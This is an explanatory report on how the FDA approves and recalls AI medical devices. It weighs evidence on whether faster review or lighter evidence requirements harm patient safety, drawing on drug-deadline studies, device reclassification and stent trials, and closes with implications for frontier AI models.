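# Speed versus rigor in AI approval: what the record of medical devices shows and what it implies for frontier models

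## How medical AI devices are approved and recalled

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices sold in the United States, from bandages and pacemakers to software that reads scans. Since 1995 it has authorized more than 1,600 devices that use artificial intelligence (AI). The result is a thirty-year record of a government agency checking AI products before sale and tracking what goes wrong afterwards.

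Makers, doctors and patients all have reasons to want faster approval. Patients cannot benefit from a working device until it is approved, but one that does not work can hurt them as soon as it is on sale. Streamlining, meaning any change that speeds up approval, may shorten the wait without reducing scrutiny. It may also reduce the evidence a maker has to produce or make the review less thorough. Whether faster approval makes devices less safe probably depends a good deal on whether it reduces the wait, the evidence or the review.

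### Risk classes and pathways

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. According to its guide for manufacturers, *How to Study and Market Your Device*, Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, have minimal potential for harm, and Class II devices have more. Class III devices sustain or support life, are implanted, or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. In an FDA training presentation, *How is My Medical Device Classified?*, Piermatteo reports that 35 percent of devices are in Class I, 53 percent in Class II and 9 percent in Class III, with the rest unclassified.

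Requirements increase with a device's class. All device makers must register with the FDA, list their products, follow good manufacturing practice and label their products properly, unless a regulation exempts them. These requirements are called general controls. For Class II, the agency can add special controls for a particular type of device, such as a performance standard or a specific kind of test data. Small differences between products can put them in different classes. An electronic stethoscope is in Class II and needs review before sale, while a manual one is in Class I and does not.

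Most Class II devices and some Class I devices need 510(k) clearance from the FDA. The maker picks a predicate, an earlier device already legally on sale, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. According to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the difference raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and submit data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The data can come from engineering tests and software validation, and only some 510(k)s need clinical evidence. The FDA therefore compares the new device with its predicate and does not have to find that patients do better with the new device than without it. If the evidence for the predicate has gaps, devices cleared by comparison with it can inherit them.

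A device with no predicate goes into Class III by default. If its risk is low to moderate, the maker can use the De Novo pathway to request Class I or II. The maker must then show that general controls, with special controls where necessary, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. This is a heavier burden than a 510(k) because the evidence must be about the device itself. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type with its own rules, and later devices, including competitors', can use the first as a predicate for a 510(k).

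Premarket approval (PMA) is the most demanding pathway and the normal one for Class III devices. The maker must supply valid scientific evidence, including clinical evidence, that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. A clinical study may need approval from both the FDA and an ethics board before it starts, which is a large part of why this route is slow and expensive.

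*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) uses "cleared" for the 510(k), "approved" for the PMA, and "authorized" for all three pathways. Popular accounts often call every authorized device "FDA-approved", which is nearly always wrong for AI devices.

### The AI devices on the FDA's list

In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's public list of authorized AI devices in September 2026. Radiology accounted for 1,230, or 76 percent, and cardiology was second with 154. Of the total, 1,553 devices (96 percent) had 510(k) clearance, 40 had come through the De Novo pathway and 21 had premarket approval.

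Authorizations have grown steeply. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported 331 in 2025, the most in any year so far. But the mix of pathways has hardly changed. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 96.7 percent of the 691 AI devices on the FDA's list by July 2023 had come through the 510(k) pathway.

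The list is incomplete because the FDA finds entries mainly by searching for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions, and it can miss devices whose summaries don't use those terms. According to Mesko, the list includes no device built on generative AI or a large language model. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

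### One product from submission to recall

Suppose a small company builds BrainFlag, an invented product typical of the list. The software checks each new head scan and moves any with a suspected bleed to the top of the radiologist's queue. A radiologist still reads every scan. Any benefit would come from patients with bleeds getting treatment sooner.

The company looks up similar products in the FDA's classification database and finds that they are Class II devices, subject to a 510(k). For its predicate, it chooses a competitor's software that also flags brain bleeds. The intended use is the same, but BrainFlag uses a different algorithm, so the company needs performance data. It runs BrainFlag on 300 stored scans, half of which show bleeds that specialists have already confirmed.

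A test of that size would be ordinary. Lin and colleagues found a median sample of 300 among the AI devices whose public summaries gave one. They also found that most of the summaries that gave the timing of data collection reported retrospective data, meaning data gathered in the past. BrainFlag flags 138 of the 150 bleeds, a sensitivity of 92 percent. With so few bleeds, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 96 percent. If one scanner model supplied only five of the 300 scans, a weakness on that scanner would barely affect the overall result.

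The company files electronically. FDA reviewers compare the intended uses, ask whether the new algorithm raises different questions of safety, and review the data. They usually decide within 90 days. If they found BrainFlag not equivalent, the company could submit new data or apply for De Novo classification or premarket approval. Here they send a clearance letter, and the company can start selling the same day. The FDA does not typically inspect a maker's premises before clearing a 510(k), but it may do so at any time afterwards.

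Eight months later, a hospital complains that BrainFlag left a bleeding patient's scan at the bottom of the queue. Treatment began two hours late, and the patient suffered lasting damage. The company must now file an adverse event report, a notice to the regulator that a device may have malfunctioned or caused harm. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* give manufacturers 30 calendar days from when they learn of a death, a serious injury or a reportable malfunction. The deadline is five days when action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

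The threshold for a report is deliberately low. Under FDA rules, it is enough that the device "may have caused or contributed" to the injury, so a report records a suspicion and does not prove the cause. The FDA receives 2 to 4 million reports a year, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress. The FDA posts redacted versions in a public database called MAUDE. In March 2026, it launched a single platform for analyzing reports on all the products it regulates, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

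Some device failures also go unreported. According to GAO, an FDA investigator discovered in 2023 that a warming blanket for hypothermia patients had overheated and burned people's skin, and that the manufacturer had not reported the burns as the law required. The blanket was recalled in December 2024. Failures of software like BrainFlag could go unreported for a more innocent reason, because a radiologist who finds a bleed an hour late may attribute the delay to a busy night rather than the software.

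BrainFlag's engineers trace the miss to one model of scanner, whose images the software misreads. They write a patch and notify every customer. This is a recall, even though no hospital sends anything back. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* explains that a recall can mean either removing a device or correcting it where it is, when the device violates the law the agency enforces. Lin and colleagues list similar recalls of real AI devices. One device had low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis, another could bring up a different patient when a doctor compared scans, and two could show images flipped.

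The company must report the correction within 10 working days of starting it, under the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*. The company also writes a recall strategy, which sets how far down the distribution chain the warning goes and how many customers it will check on afterwards, from all of them to none. FDA staff can recommend changes to the strategy, but they told GAO that they have no legal power to impose them when the manufacturer initiated the recall.

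The agency then evaluates the hazard and classifies the recall. After the company reports that it has finished, the FDA closes the recall once it is satisfied that the company has made all reasonable efforts. Among recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and had closed by the time of GAO's audit, those in the middle hazard class took an average of 479 business days from start to finish, close to two years. An open recall is therefore poor evidence that a fault persists, since BrainFlag's customers, for example, might have installed the patch in the first week.

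### Recall classes, and who starts a recall

Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order from device classes, so a Class I device is the least risky kind but a Class I recall is the most serious. The examples and counts below come from GAO, which examined all 3,934 device recalls begun in those five fiscal years.

| Recall class | Hazard | Example | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Blood pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart | 350 (9%) |
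| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Joint replacement parts in defective bags that exposed them to oxidation | 3,468 (88%) |
| III | Harm unlikely | Breathing circuit with the wrong expiration date on its packaging | 116 (3%) |

BrainFlag's recall could be Class I or Class II, the two most serious classes. A radiologist eventually reads every scan, which supports Class II, but a two-hour delay could harm a patient with a brain bleed, which supports Class I.

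Manufacturers start almost all recalls. In 96 percent of GAO's cases, the manufacturer had found the problem itself. In another 145 cases, the FDA identified the violation and the manufacturer then acted, and in one case the agency had to formally request the recall. The FDA ordered none of these recalls. Congress gave it the power to do so in 1990, and it has used that power four times, most recently in 1992. All other recalls are called voluntary, although a company that refuses can face an FDA order or court action. Because manufacturers find most of the problems themselves, the number of recalls depends on how hard they look for faults as well as on how many faults there are.

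### Five ways to speed up approval

A regulator that wanted products like BrainFlag on sale sooner could set its reviewers a deadline. The company would still submit the same 300 scans, so the deadline would have to shorten either the wait before review or the review itself. A shorter wait would lose little, but in a shorter review, reviewers would read less of the file or ask fewer questions.

Comparison with an earlier product reduces the evidence a device maker has to produce. BrainFlag's maker did not have to run a trial showing that patients recover better, because it could point to a competitor's product. This saves years and a lot of money, and it is reasonable when the earlier product is well studied and the new one resembles it.

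The FDA's form of priority status, Breakthrough designation, is for devices that treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. According to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls*, a device must promise more effective treatment and meet one of several other criteria, such as having no alternative on the market. Its maker may then get faster attention from the FDA and more flexible expectations for clinical trials, so the designation can reduce the evidence required as well as the wait.

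Exempt devices do not need a submission. Piermatteo reports that 93 percent of Class I devices and some Class II devices are exempt from the 510(k). General controls still apply to them, and a device loses its exemption if, for example, it has a new intended use or uses a fundamentally different technology. A regulator can get a similar result through enforcement discretion, by keeping a requirement in place but choosing not to enforce it.

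The remaining way is for the FDA to let the maker sell the device with less evidence and collect the rest after launch. This postmarket evidence is data on safety and performance from actual use. For BrainFlag, fifty hospitals would produce thousands of scans from many scanners, which would probably expose the fault that did not show up in the 300 test scans. But patients bear the risk in the meantime, and the method fails if nobody collects the data or acts on them.

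One device can benefit from several of these shortcuts at once. For example, a device with Breakthrough designation may also go through the 510(k) pathway, with a deadline on the review. If it is later recalled, it is hard to say which shortcut, if any, caused the problem.

### How frontier models differ

The developer of a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, does most of the testing before release and decides whether the results are good enough. Outside evaluators and government bodies also examine some models, but no US statute requires a developer to obtain approval before release, whereas BrainFlag's maker could not legally sell it until the FDA authorized it. A frontier model also has no single intended use. FDA reviewers could ask how often BrainFlag misses a bleed because its maker had told them what the product was for. Reviewers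 of a model that writes code, answers medical questions and operates other software have no single purpose to test it against, and usually no obvious predicate already established as safe.

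## How review time and deadlines affect regulatory mistakes

A regulator deciding on a product like BrainFlag can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve a harmful product, or it can delay or refuse a good one. If the FDA clears BrainFlag with its scanner fault, some patients with brain bleeds wait too long for treatment. If BrainFlag works well but the FDA delays it for six months, patients with bleeds also wait too long, because their hospitals have no tool to move their scans up the queue.

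Approving a harmful product leaves more of a record than delaying a useful one. A hospital can report a bleed that its software missed, but nobody files an adverse event report because useful software was not yet on sale. If a company never develops a product because approval would cost too much, the loss may leave no record at all.

Regulators face pressure both to hold products back and to approve them. They get blamed for the harm they let through and not for the benefit they hold back, so people often conclude that they must be too cautious. But an approval counts as output right away, while side effects can take years to show up, as Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) point out in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. Companies, and sometimes patients, also resist refusals. We therefore can't tell from incentives alone whether regulators more often approve harmful products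 or hold back beneficial ones.

### When more review is worth the delay

More review is worth having when

chance of a serious defect × chance that the extra review finds it × harm avoided > cost of the delay.

Suppose a product has a 5 percent chance of a serious defect that would do 100 units of harm if it reached patients. Two more months of review would do 2 units of harm, 1 for each month that patients go without the product. If the extra review finds 60 percent of such defects, it prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 units of harm on average and is worth the delay. If it finds only 20 percent, it prevents 1 unit, which is less than the delay causes. The benefit and harm are equal when the review finds 40 percent.

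The same arithmetic applies to each month of extra review. Suppose the first month finds 50 percent of defects and the second finds another 10 percent. Together they prevent 3 units of harm, while the delay causes 2. But the second month prevents only 0.5 units and causes 1, so the regulator should stop after the first, even though two months of extra review would be better than none.

Extra review often avoids less than the total harm a defect could do, because someone may catch the defect after launch. If hospitals would notice BrainFlag's fault within a week and a patch took a day, catching it in review might avoid 10 units of harm instead of 100, and even a review that found 60 percent of defects would prevent only 0.3 units on average. Surgeons can't patch a faulty hip implant, so the harm avoided is much closer to the total. The harm from delay also varies. Hospitals that already use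 a competitor's bleed detector lose little by waiting for BrainFlag, while patients with an untreatable disease may lose a lot by waiting for the first drug that works.

The rule leaves out the possibility that extra review leads a regulator to refuse a good product by mistake. The expected loss from such refusals should be added to the loss from delay.

The chance that extra review finds a defect is the hardest number to estimate. Nobody can observe it directly, because a device with a missed defect looks the same as a sound one until patients get hurt.

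### What a clean test can rule out

How much reviewers can find depends partly on how much testing there is to review. If a product passes all n independent tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its true failure rate is about 3/n, a rule of thumb called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

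BrainFlag missed 12 of its 150 bleeds, so the rule doesn't apply to it. A rival that flagged all 150 could still have a true miss rate as high as 2 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rival misses no more than one bleed in a thousand, its maker would need to test it on about 3,000 confirmed bleeds without a miss.

The tests also have to be independent and resemble actual use. If one scanner model supplied only five of the test scans and the software read all five correctly, the failure rate on that scanner could still be as high as 45 percent. (The shortcut gives 60 percent, because it overshoots when n is this small.)

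A reviewer who spends four months on a file instead of two might notice a mislabeled scan or a missing group of patients, and could then ask for more data. But the extra time doesn't itself add cases to the sample, and reading the same 300 scans more slowly can't rule out a rare failure that none of them contains.

Researchers have tried to separate the effects of review time from those of evidence requirements using natural experiments, where a rule or a calendar date changes how regulators treat some products but not others. The most direct evidence on review time comes from drugs.

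### Faster drug reviews after 1992

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, and in return the agency aims to act on regular applications within about ten months and priority applications within about six. The act did not itself reduce the evidence that companies had to submit, so it is more useful for studying the effects of review time than the effects of evidence requirements.

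Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues report in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that drug approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attribute about two-thirds of the drop to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act and its renewal, mostly in the first five years. That is between six and seven months of earlier access.

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) used data on drug sales, review times and safety withdrawals to estimate the effects of faster review. It valued the combined gain to patients and manufacturers at $14 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. It estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of at most 56,000 life-years.

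They describe the 56,000 as an extreme upper bound, and it is one for withdrawals, because they blamed the act for every safety withdrawal since it took effect and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even so, the smallest estimated gain is two and a half times the largest estimated loss. This is probably the strongest result in favor of speed in the literature on drug review.

The main gap is that the estimate counts only drugs that were taken off the market. A rushed reviewer might approve a useful drug at too high a dose or miss a dangerous interaction, and the drug would stay on sale and keep hurting people. The estimate also converts economic gains into life-years rather than counting patients who lived longer. In a separate paper, Philipson and Sun put the gain from faster review at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.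 Faster review still comes out ahead when the lowest gain is paired with the highest safety cost, but by only $1.4 billion.

Warnings added after approval would reflect some of the harm that doesn't lead to a withdrawal. The most serious kind is the boxed warning, or black box warning, which appears prominently on a drug's label. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 act and found no statistically significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings. Several of them worked for the FDA, which had an obvious interest in the answer. The result doesn't rule out a modest increase, but it counts against the claim that faster review made new drugs much more dangerous.

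The act gave the FDA money as well as deadlines, and the agency used the money to hire reviewers, so it could finish the same work in fewer months. This history mostly supports well-funded deadlines. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a regulator has to work faster without more staff.

### Approvals just before a deadline

An average can hide what happens to applications decided close to a deadline. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, approvals clustered before the deadlines, and those drugs were more likely to have safety problems once they were on sale. Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, challenged the finding in the same journal, and Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn issued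 a correction.

Four years later, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that these approvals were linked to more withdrawals, severe safety warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables and the dataset contained several clear errors. When they corrected the data and added the missing variables, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant.

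Confounding is a serious problem here because difficult applications take longer to review. Suppose a drug has a worrying side effect in one trial, and reviewers spend months asking the company about it. They will probably approve the drug near the deadline, and it is also more likely than most to need a warning later. A study would find more safety problems among near-deadline drugs even if no reviewer had rushed.

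Two studies from 2017 did not settle the question. In one, Schick and other FDA researchers examined more than 200 new drugs that companies had submitted since November 1997 and launched before 2010. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, 11 of the drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 received boxed warnings. Neither how close a drug's approval was to the deadline nor the size of its clinical trials predicted either outcome. But with only 11 withdrawals, the researchers could have detected only a very large effect on withdrawals.

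Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that 32 percent had a safety event during a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The rate was significantly higher among drugs approved near the deadline and among those approved before confirmatory trials.

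The studies may disagree partly because they counted different events. Of the 123 events in the Downing study, 59 were FDA safety communications, which are public notices about a risk, and only three were withdrawals. The FDA researchers counted withdrawals and boxed warnings but not safety communications. A deadline could plausibly lead reviewers to miss risks that call for a notice without leading them to approve many drugs that are later withdrawn. A deadline effect is therefore possible, but none of these studies can really separate the effect of a rushed review from the effect of a drug being difficult to evaluate.

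### Approvals in December

Cohen and colleagues avoided part of that problem by looking at dates that have no formal role in drug review, such as the end of the year. An application's deadline depends on when the company submitted it, so there is no particular reason for hard cases to come due in December. If regulators still rush to finish reviews before the holidays, comparing those decisions with others is a better test of how haste affects them.

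Regulators seem to try to finish pending reviews before holidays and the end of the year. About 15 percent of US drug approvals between 1980 and 2016 came in December, compared with about 8 percent if approvals had been spread evenly over the year. In a group of other countries and the EU, the figure was 21 percent. US approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, while approvals elsewhere did not. In China, Japan and South Korea, approvals rose before Lunar New Year.

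Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more adverse event reports than drugs for the same diseases approved at other times in the same year. The US estimate is fairly imprecise after adjustment for disease and year, and is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The European estimate is firmer. Drugs approved in the last ten days of a month also had more reports. In years when an unusually large share of approvals came in December, the December drugs had even more reports, as one would expect if workload were the cause.

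The researchers checked several other explanations. December drugs were no more novel than others, and their reviews had not taken unusually long, so agencies were apparently not saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. The pattern also remained after the researchers adjusted the US figures for market size, to account for popular drugs getting more reports because more people take them. Drugs due for a decision in December, based on their submission dates, had no more reports than others, so companies had not timed their weakest applications for a lax December. The excess appeared only among drugs that regulators approved that month.

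This makes Cohen and colleagues' study better evidence on haste than the formal-deadline studies, though it still shows only an association and measures reports rather than harm. The researchers estimate that rushed review causes at least 1,400 deaths a year in the US and the EU. With 77 December drugs a year and about 1,200 reports for a typical drug, a 20 percent excess comes to around 18,500 extra reports. They then apply the share of US reports that involve a death, which is 7.6 percent. This treats every reported death as caused by the drug, so the figure could be far too high. Under other assumptions, their estimate rises to 9,000.

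Cohen and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether rushed review does more harm than good overall, because they have no data on the patients whom the drugs helped. If regulators are normally too strict, a more relaxed December might bring them closer to the right standard, though it would be strange to relax it only for drugs that happen to reach the end of the queue at Christmas. They suggest capping the number of approvals in a month at twice the average of the previous eleven months, or giving drugs approved in a rush a final check in January. Either would delay the affected drugs by a few weeks at most, which is worth accepting if the effect is anywhere near as large as they estimate.

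Reviews became ten months shorter after 1991 without a clear rise in boxed warnings, yet drugs approved in a year-end rush seem to have more problems. One plausible explanation is that the total length of a review matters less than whether reviewers run out of time at the end. A regulator that shortens reviews by hiring people and starting sooner may make few additional mistakes, while one that only sets an earlier deadline could create a similar rush in the final weeks of every review.

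The FDA is now testing much shorter reviews than any of these studies cover. Its Commissioner's National Priority Voucher pilot promises decisions on selected drugs in one to two months. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, calls these timelines "unnecessarily and dangerously short" and has asked the agency to pause the program. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026) also argues that the expedited timeline is dangerous for consumers. The older studies don't show that these critics are right, but they also give little reason to think the faster reviews are safe, because the effects of a cut from 24 months to 14 are a poor guide to the effects of a cut from ten months to two.

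### Moving devices to a lower risk class

Evidence requirements are harder to study than deadlines, because regulators rarely change them for some products while leaving them unchanged for similar ones. The FDA does something close to this when it moves a type of device to a lower risk class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied how these moves affected safety, competition and new inventions.

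A move from Class III to Class II usually replaces premarket approval with a 510(k). The review gets shorter, but the main change is that makers may no longer need clinical trials. A move from Class II to Class I usually removes the submission altogether, so researchers can't use it to separate the effect of evidence from the effect of review. The savings for makers are large. In an industry survey that Rogers cites, mostly of young companies, a premarket approval cost an average of $75 million, while a 510(k) cost $24 million and delayed a product by ten months.

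Rogers matched each reclassified type of device with similar types that stayed in their class, and compared how the two groups changed. If serious adverse events rose everywhere because hospitals started reporting more, the comparison would cancel that out. Rogers also repeated the analysis using devices for similar ailments as the comparison group, and again using devices that the FDA reclassified later.

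After the moves from Class III to Class II, companies filed at least 140 percent more patents, and many more firms entered the market. Serious adverse events did not change consistently, but the results are too uncertain to show that dropping the trials was safe. There were only 12 such moves, and in Rogers's preferred comparison the estimate for hospitalizations rose by a meaningful but not statistically significant amount. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a discussion of an earlier version of Rogers's paper, Fiedler described the adverse event results for these moves as having "mixed signs" and being somewhat noisy.

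More surprisingly, Rogers's estimates suggest that devices became safer and care became cheaper when the FDA moved device types from Class II to Class I, which removed a review. Annual hospitalizations were 61 to 71 percent lower than Rogers would have expected without the change. Deaths appeared to fall too, although they were already rare, at about one every five years for each type of device. The share of device types with at least one new patent emphasizing safety roughly doubled. Prices of the medical procedures that used the devices fell by 32 percent, or by 14 percent when Rogers used human coders instead of an AI model to match devices with procedures.

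Rogers's main explanation is that makers became easier to sue. In the 1990s, a company whose device had been through 510(k) review could often use this as a defense in court. Companies lost that defense when the requirement was removed, so those with a lot of money to lose had more reason to prevent injuries. Two other results fit this explanation. Safety improved more at large companies than at small ones, which can go bankrupt instead of paying damages. Safety also did not improve when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, by which time makers no longer had this defense to lose.

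The 2015 result suggests that the safety gains came from greater legal liability, not from removing review. It is still a point in favor of deregulation, since safety did not get detectably worse in 2015 either. But a regulator that dropped review without increasing liability should probably expect lower costs and more competition, not safer devices.

The FDA also chose device types that already had few adverse events, so the results apply to the safer devices within a class and not to a device chosen at random. The main figures are counts of reports, which could fall because doctors used a device less. Rogers adjusted for use in 15 of the types that moved to Class I, and the decline remained. Makers might also have reported fewer injuries once the FDA was paying less attention. Rogers thinks this unlikely, because the agency enforces the reporting rules strictly and reports did not fall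 after the 2015 change.

Older types of device did better after reclassification, presumably because makers and doctors already knew how they failed. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II can be expected to improve safety, rather than worsen it, once the type has been on the market for about 30 years. For a move from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. These thresholds are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered data. By this measure, more than 80 percent of Class III device types and a quarter of Class II types are old enough for a lower class, though few types of AI device are likely to be close to the 63-year threshold.

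### Earlier access to stents in Europe

Coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, offer a cleaner test of how much evidence is worth collecting. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) examines their use in the US and the European Union from 2004 to 2013. During that period, the EU required makers to show that a stent was safe, and private organizations certified it. The FDA also required evidence that the stent was effective, which often meant a large randomized trial.

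European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents, compared with 11 in the US. Stents that eventually reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. Of the European products, 81 percent never reached the US, although these made up only 23 percent of the stents that European doctors used. If even a few were better than what American patients could get, the stricter policy harmed patients by denying them better stents, and no adverse event database would have recorded that harm.

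But European doctors also knew less about what they were implanting. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 20 percent of the stents sold only in Europe, against 85 percent of those with FDA approval. Those trials averaged 280 patients for the Europe-only stents and 1,313 for the FDA-approved ones. Recruiting the extra patients took about nine more months. The delay that Grennan and Town measured was therefore mostly time spent collecting evidence, so their study is of very little help in deciding how long FDA staff should take to read that evidence.

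European doctors' choices during the American trials help show whether the extra evidence was worth having. Their use of the stents being tested increased and became steadier over time. Stents outside the trials showed neither pattern, even though doctors had been just as unsure about them at the start. Doctors probably learned from the trials which stents worked and became more willing to use them. Review can therefore help the makers of good products as well as their patients, a benefit people often overlook when they argue about the cost of regulation.

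Grennan and Town then built an economic model to weigh this information against the delay and cost of trials. Total benefit was greatest with trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than the EU required, which was statistically indistinguishable from what the FDA already required. The EU could have gained 3 to 7 percent by requiring more testing before sale. It also benefited from the stricter US requirements. If the US had lowered them to the EU level, European patients and companies would have lost 6.4 percent.

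This is the best evidence that a long wait can be worth it, but it comes from one product in one decade. Grennan and Town themselves warn on an LSE blog against extrapolating carelessly from stents. The study also can't show what would happen if a regulator stopped requiring evidence of safety, because both regions required it. In their model, the best trial length gets shorter as trials become more expensive and longer as existing products improve, because patients who can already get a good stent lose less by waiting for a new one.

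The value-of-delay rule explains most of the apparent contradiction between the stent results and Rogers's results. New stents varied a lot in quality and nobody could tell in advance which were better, so a trial had a good chance of finding something important. A decades-old device with few reported injuries is unlikely to have a serious defect, and another review is unlikely to find one if it does, so even a short delay can do more harm than good.

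Grennan and Town also modeled what would happen if regulators allowed earlier sale and collected better data afterwards. If doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from a trial, at no extra cost, the total benefit would rise by 15 to 18 percent. They call this an extreme case, and European experience at the time was far from it. No one systematically linked the stents doctors implanted to patients' outcomes, and Grennan and Town found almost no sign that doctors were learning from use alone.

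## Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

In the American stent trials, makers tested each new stent on patients. A maker using the 510(k) pathway can usually skip that step, because it only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. About 96 percent of the AI devices on the FDA's list reached the market this way, so the evidence behind them depends largely on how the agency interprets "substantially equivalent".

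Congress left the FDA a lot of room to decide which devices were "substantially equivalent" to earlier ones. A 1976 House committee report, quoted in the FDA's 1986 memo for reviewers, *Premarket Notification Review Program*, said the term should cover more than identical devices. In 1990, Congress wrote the FDA's working test for equivalence into law.

### From choosing a predicate to the FDA's decision

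Transpara is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram while a radiologist reads it. It also scores the exam from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer. Its Dutch maker, ScreenPoint Medical, applied for 510(k) clearance in 2018. Innolitics' *K181704 · Screenpoint Medical B.V* reproduces the company's public summary of its case. (Innolitics is a consultancy that prepares 510(k)s for device makers.)

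ScreenPoint first had to choose a predicate. According to the Johner Institute, another consultancy, the options include devices on sale before 1976, devices the FDA has put in Class I or II, and devices with their own 510(k) clearance. ScreenPoint chose OsteoDetect, software that helps doctors find wrist fractures on X-rays. The FDA had authorized OsteoDetect through the De Novo pathway only about a month before ScreenPoint filed, so the predicate had almost no track record.

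Reviewers then ask whether the two devices have the same intended use, and the answer depends on how broadly that use is described. In narrow terms, one device is for finding breast cancer and the other is for finding broken wrists. ScreenPoint described both as helping clinicians find and characterize abnormalities in medical images without replacing their judgment. It acknowledged that the disease, the type of image and the patients differed, but argued that these differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA treats such details as "indications for use", and new indications do not necessarily mean a new intended use.

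Reviewers next compare the new device's technology with the earlier device's. In the FDA's decision flowchart, which DiMe (the Digital Medicine Society) reproduces, devices with the same intended use and the same technology are equivalent. If the technology differs, reviewers ask whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If so, the device cannot be cleared. Otherwise, they decide whether the maker's test methods are acceptable and whether the data show equivalence.

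The "different questions" test is easier to pass than it sounds. Missing a cancer is much worse than missing a wrist fracture, but for both products the question is how often the software misses something or raises a false alarm. ScreenPoint argued this when it compared the two devices' risks.

ScreenPoint tested Transpara alone on stored mammograms from several European countries, and it marked 94 percent of malignant calcifications and 72 percent of malignant soft-tissue lesions. The company also had 14 US radiologists read 240 stored mammograms twice, once with Transpara and once without, at least a month apart. Their average AUC was 0.866 without Transpara and 0.886 with it. AUC is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without, so Transpara helped them rank about two more pairs in every hundred correctly. Twelve of the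 14 did better with Transpara, and reading took about as long with it as without.

Of the 240 mammograms, 100 showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. A sample like this is an efficient way to test whether software helps radiologists recognize cancer, but it can't show how they behave when nearly every scan is normal, or whether any patient lives longer.

The FDA can put a file on hold and ask for more information. The maker generally has up to 180 days to answer, and time on hold does not count toward the agency's 90-day goal. According to FDA records, the agency received Transpara's 510(k) on June 27, 2018, and cleared it on November 21, 147 days later. The clearance letter refers to a submission received on October 19, which suggests that ScreenPoint had sent more material. The FDA may therefore have met its goal even though the company waited almost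 five months.

If the FDA finds a device equivalent, the device goes into the same class as its predicate and has to meet the same requirements.

Because ScreenPoint could not directly compare the accuracy of a wrist product and a breast product, it argued that OsteoDetect had also reduced doctors' errors in a study of similar design. Much of the protection for patients came from the special controls that the FDA wrote when it authorized OsteoDetect. These controls require makers of this type of software to test it on representative cases and show that doctors perform better with it. ScreenPoint would have had to do this whichever predicate of that type it chose, so its use of a wrist device is less alarming than it first appears.

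### How far a chain of predicates can stretch

Transpara later became a predicate itself. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the ancestry of 98 radiology devices that help doctors detect, diagnose or prioritize disease. The makers of eight breast-cancer devices claimed equivalence to Transpara, and a prostate-cancer device also descends from it. On another branch, the maker of a device that detects collapsed lungs used fracture software as its predicate. Another company obtained clearance for software that looks for heart disease on ultrasound by comparing it with software for breast lesions on ultrasound.

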